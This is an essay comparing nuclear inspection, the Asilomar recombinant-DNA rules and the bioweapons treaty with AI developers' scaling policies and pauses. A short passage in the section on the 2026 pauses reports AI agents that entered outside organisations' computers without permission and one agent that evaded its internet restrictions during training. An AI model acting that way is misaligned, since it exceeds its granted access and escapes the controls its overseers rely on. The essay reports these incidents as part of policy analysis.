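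The agreement with Iran depended, however, on continued political consent. The Security Council resolution endorsing it, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, was set to expire ten years after the agreement's formal adoption. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the early-notice rule for new facilities, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops.

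Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but they knew less and less about the machines that might be installed in a plant they had not seen. In a statement quoted by the International Crisis Group, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency's confidence in its ability to reconstruct the record "had been declining over time". The agency calls an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record has a gap, returning inspectors can count what is in front of them, but they may be unable to establish what was made or moved during it.

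Iran also became the only country without nuclear weapons under the NPT to enrich uranium to 60%. In May 2025 the IAEA reported on nuclear work and material at four locations that Iran had never declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

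Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, but the sanctions came back into force later that month (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran ended the Cairo arrangement in November.

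### What the IAEA can account for

The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, gives the last estimates made before the attacks. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not say what had happened to most of the material.

| Item | Last information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Location and condition unverified |
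| Less enriched uranium, in the gas form used for enrichment | 8,599.6 kg on the same date | Location unknown |
| Centrifuges | No access to workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared in 2025, never inspected | Exact location unknown |
| Bushehr power station | Inspected in September and October 2026 | Regular inspections continuing |

The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi has warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The 440.9 kg figure is fairly reliable for the day before the bombing, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) notes that inspectors should check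 such material every month. By mid-November 2026, they had not checked this stockpile for 17 months.

The Isfahan plant shows how much inspection depends on luck. The agency had planned its first inspection there for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency does not know whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

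Satellite photographs provide a little of the missing information. They showed vehicles moving regularly around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still there, and in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Satellite images cannot confirm what is inside an underground container. The missing information also does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, as the Iranian news site Tabnak pointed out when it published a Persian version of the November report.

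Diplomacy came close to settling the matter once, in June 2026, four months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, with the IAEA supervising, as part of a final agreement. Three weeks later, President Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

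Iran and Western governments disagree about who is responsible for the deadlock over inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's nuclear chief replied that the agency could not demand access to sites under threat while refusing to condemn attacks on them (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Iran had restricted inspectors long before it was attacked, so the attacks do not explain the whole breakdown. But *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. A government that expects an inspection report to help its enemies choose targets has a strong reason to keep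 inspectors out, even if it is hiding nothing.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the meeting in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, did not put the text to the delegates because he saw that there was no consensus.

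By the last day, negotiators had removed an early draft's mention of Iran's non-compliance and its expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). When Viet proposed a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

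The 2015 conference had also failed, over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, as had the 2022 conference, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) notes that three consecutive conferences had never failed before, though he thinks this one came remarkably close to agreement. The treaty remains in force, and inspectors' powers do not depend on a conference document, but the failures damage the shared political commitment that makes governments willing to accept inspection and to punish those that refuse it.

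### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Robichaud argues that the number is small because most governments able to build a bomb decided against it. The usual explanation is that fissile material is hard to make.

His best evidence is a series of failed predictions. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had resisted making nuclear weapons once it was physically able to. Three years later the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected eight more countries to have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. South Africa built six and dismantled them. After India's test in 1974, the CIA thought ten other countries had the potential and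 the incentive to follow, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did.

Japan holds tonnes of separated plutonium and Germany has an enrichment plant, so scarcity of material cannot explain why neither has built a bomb. Harris counts 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, more than the number with bombs. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. He thinks the widespread belief that a respectable country does not acquire nuclear weapons may matter more than any of the controls.

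An obvious objection is that governments made this choice under pressure, and Robichaud's own account contains much of the evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on the understanding that they would not acquire nuclear weapons. Export controls made a programme slower and more expensive, and a government caught building one risked sanctions or an air strike. South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy US pressure. A government that gives up a project because its protector has found out has still made a choice, but detection changed the consequences of continuing.

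A country needs years to build the plants that produce fissile material, which gives others a chance to notice and respond, but the response does not always succeed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but most of the secret enrichment work that inspectors found in Iraq ten years later took place after the attack. Pakistan and North Korea accepted the consequences and got their weapons. Robichaud concedes that a patient cheater will probably succeed, since the treaty allows a country to come very close to building a bomb.

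The evidence therefore supports Robichaud on rich countries with powerful allies, which could have obtained the material. It supports him less on poorer or more isolated governments, because scarcity delayed them long enough for pressure to work. Restraint was also easier because only a few dozen governments had to exercise it. If people could make bombs from clay, as the consultants of 1946 imagined, every terrorist group and angry individual would have had to accept the same norm too.

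Robichaud applies this history to AI. He thinks computing power is the most likely chokepoint because people can locate and observe large clusters of servers. He also points out that the nuclear rules were weak at first and took three decades and several shocks to become strong. That precedent is encouraging for AI only if computing power remains a chokepoint for as long as uranium has.

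## Recombinant DNA rules and the AI safety levels modelled on biosafety

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another. They needed only enzymes, bacteria and fairly ordinary laboratory equipment, so governments had no scarce material to track the way the IAEA tracks uranium. The first controls came from the scientists doing the research, who agreed to stop some of it.

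The dispute started when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry genes into animal cells. His group also considered putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry a tumour virus's genes into people's intestines. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

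Donald Fredrickson, who issued the US government's rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, later wrote a history of the affair. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a field with little training in handling germs. Many of the new molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics, and researchers still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. SV40 had also contaminated early polio vaccines. By January 1973, the evidence on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, but that did not establish what new combinations of genes might do.

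Such combinations soon became easy to make. Researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA and left "sticky" ends, which joined readily to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two rings of bacterial DNA, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead the study.

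### The 1974 halt

Berg and a small group met for one day in April 1974 and published their conclusions in July. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that did not already have it. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The group also asked colleagues to "carefully weigh" any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to defer it.

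The request therefore did not apply to most of molecular biology. The group also proposed that NIH set up a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines, and that an international meeting take place early in 1975.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the halt. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. Some scientists went further than Berg had asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for restrictions that were tighter in some respects. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the request was pompous. He was angry partly because a misprint in the journal *Nature* seemed to ban research he had been doing for years.

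### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. Berg chose the guests, mostly leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Each specialist group feared that outsiders would restrict its research. A panel on bacterial DNA proposed elaborate controls. Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience. A panel on animal viruses thought existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would cover most experiments. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented and wanted safer carrier organisms first. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had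 helped write the 1974 request for the halt but now wanted it to end without the bacterial panel's restrictions.

On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued over injuries and that government agencies might impose their own rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a draft overnight and put it to a vote shortly before noon on the last day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen said he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

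An account published by the Nobel Prize organisation acknowledges that the participants had few data for a scientifically defensible judgement. The organisers asked how much protection each experiment needed while its danger was unknown, rather than trying to settle how dangerous it was.

### Matching the experiment to the containment

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended matching the strength of containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They expected to start with strict precautions and revise them as evidence arrived. They divided experiments into four risk levels, and the NIH guidelines of July 1976 set four similar levels of physical containment, P1 to P4.

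| NIH level | Main precautions in 1976 | Asilomar example at the corresponding risk level |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out | Copying unidentified DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria |
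| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving | Extending drug resistance in a highly virulent human pathogen |

Walls and air filters protect people only if laboratory workers use them properly. The British biologist Sydney Brenner therefore argued at Asilomar for also using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an approach called biological containment. The NIH guidelines included three levels of biological containment, named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades. EK1 required ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. EK2 required a version altered so that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

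The amount of material also mattered. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so at the EK2 figure a one-millilitre spill would leave about ten survivors and a ten-litre spill about 100,000. The Asilomar participants asked scientists to defer experiments on more than ten litres of culture if the organisms might make a harmful product. They also wanted scientists to defer copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and DNA containing toxin genes, because the participants thought no existing containment was good enough. The halt thus ended for most work but continued for the most dangerous experiments.

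### From a request to a rule

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had created after the 1974 request, met for the first time the day after Asilomar. It adopted the draft statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and the guidelines replaced them 17 months later. NIH could withdraw money from scientists who broke the rules, so compliance was no longer purely voluntary. Each institution also had to set up a local committee to review proposed experiments and check its facilities. These committees knew the laboratories well, but at first their members came largely from the institutions they supervised. In 1978 NIH required at least a fifth of the members to come from outside the institution.

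In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists opposed it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 work there. A board of residents who did no such research questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 the board decided that P3 work could proceed with some precautions beyond the federal ones, and the council made them law the next month.

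Congress debated several bills to control the research and passed none, but Cambridge did enact a local control. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this in its history, which says that no proposed federal, state or local control became law. The Cambridge board's experience weakens the argument that only specialists could judge the risks, because its members heard much the same evidence as NIH and reached a similar conclusion.

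Evidence gradually reduced the fears. In 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered that year that most animal genes contain interruptions bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria given such a gene would seldom make the animal's protein by accident. NIH researchers then put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and exempted more experiments over the following years.

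### Why scientists complied

Most of the scientists who could do the experiments deferred in 1974 worked in well-known laboratories, met at the same conferences and knew what their rivals were doing. NIH paid for most of the American research and some of the European research, so few scientists could ignore it. The halt covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Berg's group had also named the meeting where scientists would decide how to resume.

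Scientific publishing probably also helped. Fredrickson notes that scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing the evidence before anyone else. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment could not have claimed the result without admitting to the breach. Researchers who stopped also knew that their competitors would find it hard to benefit from carrying on, which made it easier to stop.

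Voluntary rules did not always work even in this small community. In the early 1970s Lewis persuaded NIH to send samples of potentially dangerous viruses only to researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat gene for insulin used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of this from a journalist. Researchers were least reliable when a precaution was hard for others to observe or when they were close to winning a race, and both conditions are common in commercial AI development.

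### Critics and defenders

The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety. They excluded the ethics of altering human genes and the deliberate use of the technique to make weapons, even though the treaty banning biological weapons came into force the following month. Defenders argue that the participants could not have agreed on such questions in less than four days, and that a narrow agreement was better than none. That justifies the meeting's agenda, but it does not explain why NIH's later rules barely addressed deliberate misuse.

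Critics also objected to scientists judging their own work. Members of Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, wrote to the conference asking for the halt to continue until the public could take part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Supporters of Asilomar point out that the scientists restricted their own research before anyone had been harmed, and did so with lawyers and journalists present. The National Library of Medicine also credits them with easing public fears. Fredrickson's account suggests that this is overstated, since he describes half a decade of angry hearings and lawsuits after the meeting.

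Another gap in the NIH guidelines was that they bound only those who took public money. Private companies mostly chose to follow them, and scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle had attended Asilomar. Commercial interest had started early. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces the safety dispute and the commercial hopes to some of the same research, including an experiment that put toad DNA into bacteria. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

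Some scientists complain that the rules were too strict, since none of the feared accidents happened, but Fredrickson rejects this kind of hindsight. In 1975 no one could have shown that the experiments were safe without performing them, so caution was reasonable even if the danger later proved small. The absence of accidents also does not show that the rules prevented any.

In February 2025, scientists, historians and policy specialists met again at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Their agenda included biological weapons and the use of AI in biology, so the new organisers had evidently accepted the complaint about the first agenda. They could issue only recommendations, and no funding agency was ready to turn these into rules straight away.

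### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Vermeer notes that calls for a moratorium on some AI research resemble the biologists' request of 1974. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It "modeled loosely" the levels on biosafety levels, the four graded sets of precautions that American laboratories match to the danger of the organism they handle.

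Each level commits Anthropic to apply particular safeguards if a model becomes capable of a specified kind of serious harm. The 2023 policy described the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because the company did not yet know what more capable models would be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlighted a promise to pause training or delay release whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities.

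Level 3 mainly concerns people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025. Its safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. They also include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect the same month, dropped the requirement that level 3 security withstand sophisticated employees who might steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights.

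A laboratory choosing a biosafety level usually knows which organism it has and can draw on records of past infections. But an AI developer assigning a safety level has to test each new model for abilities it may have acquired in training. Anthropic compared this to a car manufacturer whose new models might unexpectedly be able to fire a rocket.

Those tests have often failed to give a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as the biologists of 1975 would have advised. But uncertain results persuade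 few people, and Anthropic had expected a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

AI has no real equivalent of biological containment. Nearly all bacteria weakened to the EK2 standard would die outside the laboratory, even if workers had been careless. Stolen model weights keep working, so AI developers depend much more on security and access controls.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

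Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next AI safety level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits the company to meeting the stricter industry-wide standard alone. It also stops defining AI safety levels for future models, but keeps the term for safeguards already in use.

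The promise to delay now depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. The policy contains no firm promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

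In its defence, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company might make things worse, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argues that some safeguards it had envisaged are beyond any single company. A RAND study found, for instance, that nobody could yet protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable governments. The defence has some force, since the biologists of 1974 did not ask one laboratory to stop while the others continued. But a university cannot lower the precautions in its P4 laboratory because a rival has done so, and the comparison with biosafety levels had suggested that Anthropic's rules would be similarly fixed.

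The new version did add ways for outsiders to follow what the company does. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals that it will grade itself against. In some circumstances, independent experts must review an almost complete copy of the report and publish their criticisms. The reviewers cannot stop a release, whereas NIH could withhold a laboratory's grant.

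Anthropic has continued to revise its thresholds. In February, one of them covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop new weapons with catastrophic effects. Since May 2026, it has covered models that could replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that helped a team significantly without replacing those specialists might have met only the earlier wording. Anthropic thinks the new wording describes the danger better.

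Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, counts it as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The second test would not be met if AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by the same amount. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to define.

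NIH also changed its rules repeatedly, but it did so as a public agency, and the changes applied to everyone it funded. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its firm commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

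### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, within months of Anthropic's. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the lower of its two thresholds, "High", if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development as well.

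OpenAI's thresholds are simpler than Anthropic's and usefully distinguish the danger of releasing a model from the danger of building it, which is similar to the difference between selling an organism and growing it in a laboratory. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. The April 2025 version of its framework already allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection, so both companies now make some of their promises conditional on what rivals do.

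A model that crosses the top threshold can still be released. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for attacks on computer systems. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most powerful cyberattack abilities restricted.

### The pauses of 2026

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, gained access to outside organisations' computers without permission during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

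| Pause | What stopped | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, July 1974 | Two types of recombinant DNA experiment, worldwide | About seven months, with the most dangerous experiments deferred for longer | No inspectors, but colleagues and journals would see published results |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August | Mainly OpenAI |
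| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some higher-risk training, and outside tests of its models' ability to attack computers | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and running its most capable models with software tools | Until OpenAI was confident of additional safeguards | Mainly OpenAI |

Details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the September pause to an agent that had evaded its internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents earlier in the summer.

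The biologists acted on hypothetical dangers, before any accident. The AI companies paused after their own systems had caused trouble, so they had better evidence but acted late. Each company also paused alone and decided for itself when to resume, while its rivals were free to continue. In 1974 everyone affected knew that a single meeting would consider when to resume.

It was also harder for outsiders to see whether the AI companies had stopped. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the most serious OpenAI incident and published its findings on what the agents had done in August 2026, but it did not verify the pause that followed. Biologists had to reveal a breach to get credit for a discovery made through it, whereas an AI company can use the results of secret training in its products without publishing the method.

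On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A voluntary White House accord on company controls and outside auditors followed later that month.

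Unlike the 1974 request, Amodei's proposal did not ask developers to stop a named activity on a named date. Its most useful part is the evaluators, who could see unpublished work and confirm that a pause had happened if companies gave them enough access and let them report freely. Coordination between companies looked less certain. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, a September 2026 report by ETV Bharat, describes Meta's chief executive as implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, even though his company had just delayed a model.

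## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The biologists who met at Asilomar left biological weapons off their agenda, but governments had already written a treaty on the subject. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025) calls it the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of an entire category of weapons. It has 189 members, but Israel, Egypt and Syria are not among them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

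The convention has no inspectors. In the early 1970s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had strong reservations about intrusive site visits, as the Arms Control Association's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* explains. The United States also had less reason to insist on them because President Nixon had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969.

A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has complained to the Council. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council declined to investigate. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's campaign about these laboratories as disinformation. There was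 no standing inspectorate to visit the laboratories and authoritatively refute the accusation.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as vaccination or protection against an attack, justifies both the type and the amount. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. It does not list forbidden organisms or set maximum amounts.

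The same culture can therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing the same strain with the same equipment to fill a bomb would break the treaty. An inspector's instruments would give the same readings in both cases.

The quantity of an agent is some evidence of its purpose, since a tonne of anthrax would be hard to justify as vaccine research. But bacteria, unlike plutonium, multiply. Suppose a bacterium weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every half-hour. After 20 hours, 40 doublings would produce about a gram of bacteria. Another ten hours of unrestricted growth would bring the total to more than a tonne. In a real plant, food and space limit growth, but the arithmetic shows why biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. A government can keep a small lawful sample and the equipment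 to grow more, and produce the weapon only when it wants one.

Analysts call this purpose test the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that it covers pathogens nobody has yet discovered. In August 2026 the chairman of the treaty's current negotiations drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses that do not occur in nature. Article I already bans making such a virus for a weapon, whereas a treaty that listed banned organisms would have needed an amendment to cover it.

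This flexibility means that someone has to establish what a government intends. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) finds the definition sound but identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. It suggests that governments look at indicators such as technical risk, oversight by senior officials, negligence and openness. These could help governments decide which programmes to question, though a careful violator would try to make its programme look well supervised.

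Defensive research is the hardest case to judge under the convention. The *BWC Compliance Review Report* (2019) describes a dispute between people who think almost any work with defensive intent is lawful and others who think compliance requires more. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. The US government said the work was defensive and therefore legal, though it would have found it hard to accept the same explanation from Russia.

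### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official copies, and it broke the treaty from the beginning. It kept its military programme and added a second under Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that appeared to make vaccines and medicines while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. At their height, the two programmes together employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

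On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Researchers have documented at least 66 deaths over the following weeks, although New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* gives a figure of more than 100. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, and officials blamed meat from infected animals.

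Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people catch it from meat, so the official explanation could have been true. The US government voiced its suspicions in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, but had no way to visit the city. Soviet doctors repeated this explanation on a tour of the United States in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found it plausible.

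Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The damage inside the victims' chests suggested that the victims had inhaled spores. In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak.

Meselson took a team to the city the next month. The researchers interviewed relatives to find out where each victim had been on 2 April and mapped the locations. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

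Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Pasechnik's information led the British and American governments to demand access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw production capacity and test chambers that ordinary vaccine work could not explain, but their hosts insisted that everything was defensive.

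Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed in principle to let British and American experts into its military laboratories. The three governments never settled the terms, and the talks lapsed. New Paradigms Forum describes the American complaint that Russia has never properly declared the programme closed and, under Vladimir Putin, has resumed denying that it existed.

Because nobody was inspecting, the Soviet case cannot prove that a biological ban is impossible to verify, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The visitors of 1991 learned a good deal in a few days because a defector had told them what to look for, but they had no way to make their hosts admit the purpose of what they saw.

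Inspectors had more success in Iraq. Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after the Gulf War. It told UN inspectors that it had never produced biological weapons. By 1995 the inspectors had traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of this, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after a senior official defected in August it admitted putting them into weapons. This was a form of material accounting, applied to the growth medium because inspectors could not count the bacteria themselves. But it took the inspectors four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and had to let them search anywhere.

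### The inspection protocol of 2001

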